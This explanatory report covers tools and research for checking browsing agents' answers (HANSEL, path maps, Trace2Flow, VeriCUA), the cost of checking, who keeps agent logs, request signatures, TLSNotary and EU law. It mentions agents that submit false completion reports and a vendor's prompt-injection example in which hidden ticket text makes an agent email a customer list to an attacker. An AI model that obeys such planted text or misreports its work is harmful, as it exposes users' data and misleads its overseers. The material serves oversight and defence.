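Researchers first measured how much of an agent's run a person needs to see to check its answer. They collected 96 recorded runs, 74 of them on tasks from the benchmark by Xue and colleagues, and kept only tasks with exactly one right answer. Two researchers then spent about 20 hours going through all 1,177 steps. They marked a step as evidence if a person would need its content or page state to trace how the agent reached its answer. Evidence could be a price on a page, a search term or a selected filter.

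Only 297 steps, about 25%, held such evidence. The rest included homepage loads, scrolling, blocked pages, failed attempts and abandoned plans. On average, about 3 of a run's 12 steps and 2 of its 5 page visits held evidence. The agents used o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old, and current models may waste fewer steps. Still, these figures help explain why people find full traces so tiring.

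HANSEL prepares the evidence in four stages:

1. It converts the log into a list of steps. Consecutive steps at the same address count as one page.
2. GPT-5.4 receives the request, the agent's answer and this list. It selects the pages behind the answer and copies the exact text or setting that matters on each.
3. HANSEL opens the selected pages in a built-in browser and repeats the agent's recorded clicks, typing and scrolling, which brings back the filters and sort order.
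4. It highlights the selected text and settings in red. The pages are live, so the user can change a filter or continue the search from there.

In one run, the user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The agent chose the student filter and sorted by price, but searched in Highland Park, a different city. HANSEL highlights the location on the restored page, where the user can correct it without redoing the other settings.

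Zhang and colleagues compared HANSEL's selection with the pages they had marked by hand. Of the 227 pages HANSEL selected, 182 were among the 211 marked pages (80.2% precision and 86.3% recall). It missed 29 marked pages and added 45 unnecessary ones. Of the 532 passages or settings it highlighted, 446 were both visible on the page and relevant to the answer. Some of the others came from reasoning that GPT-5.4 had mistaken for page content. In the hotel run, a mistake like this could present the note "Refundable, since the filter is on" as something the booking site had stated.

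Fourteen people from a university used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary interface for another four. The ordinary interface showed the agent's answer and links to its sources, and both interfaces showed the step-by-step log. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had five minutes per task to submit the right answer, and they could search the web themselves.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
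|---|---|---|
| Average time for correctly completed tasks | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Effort for these tasks, from 1 to 7 | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Correct submissions overall | 42 of 56 (75%) | 46 of 56 (82%) |
| Correct when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89%) | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (61%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The savings in time and effort with HANSEL were statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy, four more correct submissions out of 56, was not. Screen recordings help explain the savings. People using the ordinary interface often repeated the agent's steps in their own browser. Only 2 of the 42 correct submissions with that interface came from people who never left it, compared with 23 of 46 with HANSEL.

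Confidence rose much more than accuracy, as it did for missed errors in Microsoft's third study. The HANSEL average combines right and wrong submissions, so it doesn't show whether people became surer of their mistakes. But Zhang and colleagues observed that some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, then accepted the answer without examining whether those actions were correct. Participants also knew that a researcher was watching and that they were supposed to find the right answer, so people at home would probably check less carefully.

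HANSEL would have a good chance of exposing the error in the hotel search. It would reopen the results page, tick "Free cancellation" and sort by price. If the site dropped the filter again, the user would see the box unticked and 64 hotels listed. If the filter held this time, Hotel Merian would be first in the list, and the user would wonder why the agent had recommended Hotel Linden. A screenshot can only show the unticked box and the 64 hotels. However, prices on a live page may change before the user looks, while a screenshot keeps the old ones.

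HANSEL shows the pages the agent relied on, so it can't show a better offer on a site the agent never opened. It also needs a complete log, which users of ChatGPT and Gemini don't normally receive. They can do some of the same checking by hand if the agent lists next to each link the dates, filters, sort order and login it used.

### Showing what the agent could have done differently

A result can be wrong for the user even when every claim in the report is correct. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets would cost for a school group. The agent assumes that all the students live in the state and reports the price for residents. The teacher confirms the price on the aquarium's website and has the agent buy the tickets. The group then has to pay a surcharge on arrival.

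The teacher could have avoided this by learning that the price depended on residency. A path map shows the choices an agent made and the results other reasonable choices would have produced. The specification display in Microsoft's second study listed the agent's assumptions, but a path map also shows how the result would have changed under a different assumption.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the idea on data analysis, not web browsing. They recruited 48 novice analysts who knew some statistics and gave them questions such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. For that question, nine reasonable analyses of the same data gave results that ranged from positive to negative. Participants stated their beliefs before and after seeing results that the researchers described as AI-generated. For one question they saw a single analysis, always the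 one with the highest or lowest result. For another they saw three analyses or all nine.

The researchers measured how far the results moved each person:

weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Someone who starts at 10, sees a result of 20 and ends at 16 has given that result a weight of 0.6. When people saw several analyses, they gave extreme results a weight about 0.28 lower, and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the nine results. They also spent about 138 seconds longer and found the task more mentally demanding.

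Three analyses seemed to give most of the benefit of nine, although the comparison was too small to be certain. Participants rarely thought of alternatives themselves; only six of the 48 named a specific change to the analysis when asked what they would try next. This suggests that telling users to "consider the assumptions" would achieve little unless the agent lists them.

The single result was always extreme, so the study probably overstates how much a typical single answer misleads people. The analyses also came from human experts, whereas an agent would have to find the alternatives itself and may not recognize which of its choices matter. The hotel agent could have offered a room farther from the station or a stay on different dates, but it treated Hotel Linden as refundable, so it would have had no reason to list Hotel Merian as the refundable alternative. A path map is therefore better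 at revealing unstated preferences than at catching mistakes like the lost filter.

### Turning a finished run into a diagram

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a different display, Trace2Flow, which turns the log into a diagram of the whole task. Each operation is a box connected to the operations that use its output. The user can open a box to see its input and output, or run that step again. The researchers call the diagram a post-task workflow because the user receives it after the agent has finished.

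Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed an agent's work on office tasks, such as screening job applications and sorting customer reviews. They correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task in 7 of 23 sessions (30%) without a diagram and 15 of 23 (65%) with one.

How much the diagram helped depended on whether the error changed its structure. In one task, the request had accidentally swapped two groups of news articles, so the agent sent each group to the wrong place. One of six people caught this without the diagram, and five of six caught it with the diagram. In another task, the agent read a list of old reviews but never used it to remove duplicates. None of five people caught this without the diagram, and two of six caught it with the diagram. The error appeared as a missing connection between two boxes, which is easy to overlook.

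Wu and colleagues also recorded how people checked. Those who looked only at the final output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, such as the request and the output, were right in 17 of 23. More careful people may have been more likely to compare sources, so the comparisons may not explain the whole difference. One participant who missed an error saw three applications in the folder and three rows in the results, and assumed the contents were right too.

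Every run in the study contained an error, so a participant who rejected every run would have scored 100%. The results therefore can't show whether the diagram also made people doubt correct work. The tasks were closer to office automation than to shopping.

A diagram of the hotel search would show every step in a sensible order, from filtering to sorting to opening two hotels. The user would find the error only by checking the output of each step and noticing that the filter returned 23 hotels but the sort returned 64.

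### Asking for a second run or a second agent

Users can also repeat a request, with the same agent or a different one, and compare the answers, which takes little of their time. If two runs name different hotels as the cheapest, at least one is probably wrong, and the user knows to look more closely.

Repeated runs differ often enough that comparing them is useful. An agent that succeeds once may fail at the same task the next time, and *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines three sources of this variation: randomness during the run, ambiguous instructions, and changes in the agent's approach. In *ComponentBench*, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of the tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in repeated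 runs, but passed only 12 of them every time.

Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two agents may make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether statements were true. If the models wrongly accept false statements at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept the same false statement is:

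*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false statements and another accepts 5%, both accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the rate is about 2.5%. In the worst case, the weaker model shares all of the better model's errors, and the rate is 5%, the same as with the better model alone.

Shared errors were common in the tests. Up to 37% of the statements that both models in a pair accepted were false. Choosing models from different families, such as those of two developers, did little to reduce shared errors. On one measure based on the models' internal activity, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. On another measure, the rate rose slightly.

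Two other studies also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had models estimate unknown quantities, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. A different model is therefore a better check than a second run of the same one, but it is still far from independent.

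None of these three studies involved browsing, where the website is another source of shared errors. If the booking site always drops the filter when results are sorted, two agents that filter first and then sort may both recommend Hotel Linden, even if their models are very different.

A second agent is more useful if it looks for new evidence instead of repeating the task. After the first agent finishes, the checker in *VeriCUA* lists the task's requirements, then inspects the screen, files and databases for signs that the agent met each one. It treats the first agent's final message as "asserted" evidence, which can only suggest where to look. To confirm a requirement, the checker needs "attested" evidence, such as a file that contains the saved change.

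This checker rejected about 80% of false completion reports, although it and the agents it checked both used Gemini 3 Flash. It wrongly accepted 5% to 14% of failed runs, depending on the test environment. A simpler judge that used the same model to examine the supplied observations in one pass accepted 15% to 28%. Adding a different, image-based check helped more than repeating the existing checks. The source of the evidence seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model.

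*VeriCUA* gave no verdict in 18% to 30% of cases, which is reasonable for a checker but leaves those cases to the user. In these tests it could read files and databases on the agent's machine, but a second agent that a traveler uses to check a booking can't read the booking site's database. Rosset and colleagues built a checker that works from the record of a web task, including screenshots, which it needs. It accepted almost no failed runs as successes, while two older judges accepted at least 22% and 45% of them.

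A second agent asked to "find the cheapest refundable hotel room near the station" may repeat the first agent's error. Asking it to "open the €148 room at Hotel Linden for 12 to 14 March and copy its cancellation terms, with a screenshot" sends it to the page that the first agent did not read properly, and lets the user read the terms without trusting either agent's conclusion.

### When a check is worth the time

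Checking everything could take longer than doing the task oneself. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this decision for workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. In a simplified version for consumers, the expected cost of using an agent is:

*C* = *I* + *K* + *e*(*φD* + (1 − *φ*)*L*)

*I* is the cost of the time spent writing the instructions, and *K* is the cost of the time spent checking the result. *e* is the chance of an error, and *φ* is the chance that the check catches it. If the user catches the error, they do the task themselves at cost *D*. If they miss it, they lose *L*. Without a check, *K* and *φ* are both zero. The formula ignores the price of the agent and the chance that the user rejects a correct result.

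In two hypothetical cases, the user values their time at €24 an hour and the agent makes an error in 20% of runs. A five-minute check catches 90% of those errors. The user makes errors in 2% of the tasks they do themselves.

In the low-stakes case, the user is buying a charging cable and pays €3 too much if the agent misses the cheapest suitable one. In the high-stakes case, the user is booking ten rooms for a group trip that has a 50% chance of being canceled. The agent makes the same mistake as before and recommends Hotel Linden, where the rooms cost €1,480 in total. If the trip is canceled, the user loses all of it. If the trip goes ahead, the user saves €360 compared with Hotel Merian. The average loss is therefore €560 (half of €1,480 minus half of €360).

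| | Charging cable | Ten hotel rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Time to do the task oneself | 12 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Instructions (*I*) | 2 minutes, €0.80 | 5 minutes, €2.00 |
| Check (*K*) | 5 minutes, €2.00 | 5 minutes, €2.00 |
| Loss from an uncaught error (*L*) | €3.00 | €560.00 |
| Expected cost of doing it oneself (*D*) | €4.86 | €23.20 |
| Expected cost with the agent, no check | €1.40 | €114.00 |
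| Expected cost with the agent and a check | €3.73 | €19.38 |

Checking the agent's choice of cable isn't worthwhile, because even if the user found an error, searching again would take more time than the €3 is worth. For the hotel rooms, the five-minute check saves almost €95 on average and makes using the agent slightly cheaper than searching oneself.

A check lowers the expected cost only if:

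*eφ*(*L* − *D*) > *K*

The result for the hotel rooms depends heavily on what share of the agent's errors the traveler catches. In the HANSEL test, people submitted the right answer for 68% of the tasks that the agent had got wrong. If the traveler caught only 68% of errors, using the agent would cost about €43, and searching alone would be better. The traveler would need to catch about 86% for the agent to match searching alone. Huang and colleagues find the same pattern in a more general model, where a small difference in someone's ability to spot errors can change whether they should use the AI system.

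The 20% error rate is also an assumption. Users can judge the possible loss more easily. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists how much effort it takes to check a result and whether it can be undone among the things to consider before delegating a task. *L* is smaller when a booking can be undone, because the user can still correct an error they discover later. A traveler who has confirmed that a room is refundable can therefore leave the smaller checks until after booking.

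The five minutes are best spent checking the claim that would do the most harm if it were false. For the ten rooms, that claim is "refundable", which the traveler can check by opening the €148 rate and reading the cancellation terms before paying.

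## Who keeps the full record and who may see it

A traveler who skips that check, books the ten rooms and then has to cancel may want to find out what went wrong. Several parties hold different parts of the record, and after the hotel search each would probably have the following.

| Who | Probably holds | Probably lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's provider | The request, the pages or screenshots the model received, its raw reasoning, its tool calls and the final report, for as long as the provider stores them | What happened inside the booking site |
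| The booking site | The requests it received, with times, addresses and any login | The user's instructions and the model's reasoning |
| An employer, if the user had a work account | The conversation | The agent's individual actions in the browser |
| The user | The conversation, links, any booking confirmation, and perhaps screenshots or browser history | Raw reasoning and most page content |

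Only the provider can have the full record, because everything the model reads passes through the provider's servers, even when the browser runs on the user's device. It is harder to find out how much of that record the provider keeps.

### What the providers keep

Under OpenAI's rules for the retired ChatGPT agent, chats, the agent's browsing history and screenshots stayed in the conversation until the user deleted them, and OpenAI then removed them from its systems within 90 days. A user who discovered the hotel mistake months later might still have found the screenshot with the empty filter box. A limited number of OpenAI employees and contractors could also view these records to investigate abuse or a security incident, answer a support request, handle a legal matter or, unless the user had opted out, improve the models.

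OpenAI handles information from the websites ChatGPT Work visits according to the user's data-control settings, but its guide to the cloud browser gives no retention period for page content or screenshots. OpenAI also does not say that clearing the cloud browser's cookies deletes what ChatGPT has already read.

Where a task runs also affects where its record is kept. Work conversations in the cloud sync across the web, mobile and desktop apps, while local ones stay on the user's computer, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. Someone who replaces a laptop could therefore lose their copy of a local conversation.

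Automated safety checks on Claude's actions can include the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy outside the conversation, in its record of the check. This applies to both the browser in Claude's desktop app and Claude in Chrome. Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which a provider does not store their data after processing it, but Anthropic does not support these agreements for Claude in Chrome.

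Browser history is one of the few records that users can read without the provider's help. OpenAI's Atlas did not add the pages ChatGPT visited in agent mode to the history, according to a help page that Willison quoted when the browser launched. Google's Chrome includes the agent's visits and marks them with an icon. Atlas's approach limited the history to pages the user had chosen to open, but a user trying to explain the hotel mistake could not have looked there for the address that was missing "refundable=1".

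### Workplace logs

Suppose an employee booked the ten rooms for a company trip through a work account. The company might expect to find the cause of the mistake in its own logs.

Companies that used the old ChatGPT agent could export conversations through OpenAI's Compliance API, a connection for audits and investigations, but the export left out the agent's individual actions, its requests to apps and its chain of thought. If the agent gave an employee a false report, the company would have seen the request and the report but none of the steps between them. Atlas sent no logs to the Compliance API, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* warned that agent activity might fall outside a company's rules for retention and deletion.

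The current system has more controls over who can read the logs. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, the API is available only to Enterprise and Edu customers, and only a workspace owner can grant access to conversation messages. OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days, so a company that wants to keep them longer has to download them regularly. If an employee books a trip two months ahead, the logs of the booking could be gone before anyone cancels it.

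OpenAI's documentation does not specify whether these logs include what ChatGPT Work does in a browser. *Securing ChatGPT Work* (2026), a guide from the security vendor Harmonic Security, stated in July that the logs contained prompts and responses but no files, actions or tool calls, citing an OpenAI guide for administrators. In Harmonic's example, an employee asks Work to sort support tickets and update customer records. Hidden text in one ticket makes Work export the customer list and email it to an attacker. The ChatGPT logs would show an ordinary request and response.

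Harmonic therefore advises companies to also collect logs from the connected systems, where the export and the email would appear. For a hotel booking, the equivalent would be the booking site's records, which the employer does not control.

OpenAI may have added more detail since July, and the detail varies by product. Enkrypt AI, another vendor, says its monitoring of ChatGPT Enterprise covers the tool calls made by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If so, OpenAI can supply such records to customers and has chosen to leave them out for browsing.

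Anthropic's Activity Feed records who did what and when, such as creating a chat or uploading a file, but not the text of messages. Companies with the right permission can retrieve that text separately. By default, Anthropic keeps chats indefinitely unless a user deletes them, according to its *Compliance API FAQ*. These rules cover Claude in general, and the FAQ's list of events is not specific to browsing.

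OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* explains that an employer's administrator may be able to access, export, retain or delete an employee's prompts, files, outputs and conversation history, depending on the plan. On the Business plan, members cannot automatically read each other's chats, and usage analytics do not let administrators read every chat, according to OpenAI's *Managing data sharing and privacy in ChatGPT Business*.

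In October 2026, OpenAI let Enterprise and Edu users lock chats with a PIN. A locked chat disappears from the normal history and search but remains in the compliance logs. Someone who plans a private trip on a work account therefore can't use the lock to hide it from their employer.

### How an agent signs its requests

The booking site's server handled the request to sort the list, so its log could show whether the filter was still in the address. The log may not show that an agent sent the request, because any program can copy the User-Agent header, the line of text that normally identifies the browser and operating system.

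A digital signature is much harder to fake. HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 internet standard also known as RFC 9421, lets software sign selected parts of a web request. The old ChatGPT agent signed every request this way, according to the AI Agent Index. For a search on the booking site, the process would work as follows:

1. The provider creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own domain.
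2. The agent's software chooses which parts of the request to sign, for example the name of the booking site, the type of request and the path of the page.
3. It writes these parts and their values into a text with a fixed format. It also adds details such as the time of signing, an expiry time and the name of the key. This text is called the signature base, *b*.
4. It uses the private key to compute a signature: σ = Sign(private key, *b*).
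5. It sends the request with two extra headers. Signature-Input lists the signed parts, and Signature contains σ. ChatGPT agent also sent a Signature-Agent header that named chatgpt.com.
6. The booking site rebuilds *b* from the request it received, gets the public key and computes Verify(public key, *b*, σ). The check fails if a signed part has changed or a different private key produced the signature.

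The site also has to reject expired signatures and decide which domains it trusts, since anyone can publish a key on a domain they own. If the signed text includes a new random number each time, the site can also detect when someone copies and resends an old request.

A valid signature shows that someone with the provider's private key signed the listed parts of the request. It does not identify the user or show that the user wanted the request. It covers only the listed parts, so if the software signs the path but not the query (the part of the address after the question mark), someone can add or remove "refundable=1" and the signature will still be valid.

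Every request in the hotel run could have had a valid signature. At step 4, the booking site would then have known that the request for the sorted list came from OpenAI's agent. But the mistake happened after the page came back, when the model overlooked the empty box. The agent then sent its report to the user, and the booking site never received it. OpenAI could also sign the report, but that would prove only that OpenAI's system produced it.

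Signatures mainly help websites, which can use them to let a known agent past their bot defenses or to block it reliably. ChatGPT agent's signed requests sometimes carried the same kind of User-Agent line as Chrome, so a website that relied on that line could have mistaken the agent for a person. OpenAI has instructions for websites that want to admit the newer cloud browser, but its user guide does not mention whether that browser signs its requests.

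### Agents that browse as the user

Other agents are harder for a website to distinguish from their users. Meta's Muse, a personal agent announced in September 2026, runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with a browser the user can see, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Manic's *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* (2026) reports that Muse's browsing appears to websites as the user's activity, and that Meta states this only in an engineering post.

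Atlas had a similar effect. Willison found that its User-Agent line was identical to Chrome's on a Mac. The effect is stronger with Claude in Chrome because it works in the user's own browser and accounts.

With this arrangement, the agent gets the member prices the user would get, and websites are less able to block it. But if the agent accepts a non-refundable rate, the booking site's log may show only that the customer accepted it. A customer who blames the agent would need evidence from the provider or from their own device. With a signed request, the site's log would show that an agent made the booking, though the customer might still have to pay for it.

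### Proof of what a page contained

In a dispute about cancellation terms, the most useful evidence would be proof of what the booking site sent. A screenshot is weaker because people can edit it. Saved encrypted data isn't proof either, because the browser and the website share the same secret keys during a session, and the browser's owner could use them to forge a page that seems to come from the website.

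TLSNotary, an open-source project, avoids this problem by adding a second party, the verifier. The browser's software and the verifier each hold part of the session keys, so neither can forge a response alone. They do the calculations together without revealing their parts to each other, and the website handles the session as an ordinary connection. After the session, the browser's software commits to the data, which prevents later changes. It can then reveal selected passages, such as the cancellation terms, and keep the login details hidden. The verifier can also act as a notary and sign a statement that others can check.

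For the hotel search, such a proof could show that the booking site returned 64 hotels after the sort, with the filter off. A proof of Hotel Linden's terms, made just before payment, would be even more useful, because the traveler could show what the site had displayed if the hotel later claimed that the room had never been refundable.

The proof would apply to the data the website sent, but it could not show that the model received all of it or understood it, or that the website's statements were true. It also could not prove that Hotel Linden was the cheapest, because a cheaper room might be on a page the agent never opened. Whoever runs the browser could provide proofs for the harmless pages and leave out the one from step 4.

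People who rely on the proof have to trust that the notary did not collude with whoever ran the browser. The provider runs a cloud browser, so the notary would have to be independent of the provider. The joint calculations also take more time and data than an ordinary connection, so proving one important page is more practical than proving a whole run.

Websites could provide similar evidence themselves by signing their responses, which RFC 9421 also allows. This would need no notary, but the booking site would have to take part. The guides to ChatGPT's cloud browser and Claude's browsers describe neither kind of proof.

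### What the AI Agent Index records

A person choosing between agents could consult the AI Agent Index, based at MIT, which collects what companies disclose about 30 agents, including several that browse the web. Its 2025 edition found that most developers publish little about safety, evaluations and effects on society. For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests.

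ChatGPT agent was better documented than most. Its entry lists a system card, safety tests by OpenAI, outside testing for biological risks, and the signed requests. The researchers found no rules specific to the product about how the agent should behave on websites.

The entry is less reliable on what users could see. Under monitoring and transparency, it lists a "Visible CoT and action trace documenting all activity" for ChatGPT agent (CoT stands for chain of thought). But OpenAI does not show users the raw reasoning of its hosted models. The phrase probably refers to the text in the agent's activity view, which would have been a summary. The blogger who examined an exported run also found stored thoughts that users had not seen.

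"All activity" is doubtful too. Elsewhere in the entry, the researchers describe the desktop view as "abstracted representations of windows and activity within those windows". The entry links to no source for this claim. Someone comparing products by this field would conclude that ChatGPT agent had shown its full record, when it had shown only a visible trace.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. The requirement probably doesn't apply to a consumer's hotel search. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and the companies that provide them and the organizations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

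These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. The delay would not affect the traveler, because booking a hotel is not on the high-risk list. If a recruiter used a browsing agent to screen job applicants, the duties could apply, but the logs would still be mainly for the companies and the authorities. A rejected applicant could ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision, but the Act gives the applicant no general right to read the logs.

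The Act also requires that people be able to tell when they are interacting directly with an AI system. This rule could apply when an agent writes to a hotel receptionist, but it does not require the agent to sign its requests to web servers, because a server is not a person. The Act's rules for general-purpose models require documentation of the model, but not of each run.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is more useful to a consumer because it lets anyone ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The company normally has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex. A ChatGPT user could therefore ask for stored prompts, screenshots and records of an agent's actions, where these contain personal data. California residents have a similar right to the personal information a business has collected about them.

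The page from step 4 is hard to classify because a list of 64 hotels is not normally personal data, but a stored copy linked to one person's search might be. Raw reasoning is hard to classify for the same reason. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in a residence-permit file was not itself personal data, although it contained some. In 2017, it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. A note such as "The user wants a refundable room" resembles those comments, while a passage about how to operate the sort menu has much less to do with the user.

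A company can also withhold material to protect trade secrets or other people's rights, though it should not refuse the whole request on those grounds. It can only hand over what it still has. The GDPR does not require a provider to store every screenshot in case a user asks for it, and under its storage limitation principle, companies should delete personal data they no longer need.

An employee with a managed account would normally send a request for their records to the employer. OpenAI's consumer terms and privacy policy do not apply to these accounts, and the employer decides how long to keep the data. If the employer's logs contain only prompts and responses, the employee may get only those.

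The traveler could also ask the booking site for its records. If the agent was signed in to the traveler's account, the site may be able to find and hand over any searches it has stored, including the one without "refundable=1". If the agent used a cloud browser without logging in, the site would have a record of a visit from a computer in a data center but probably could not connect it to the traveler.
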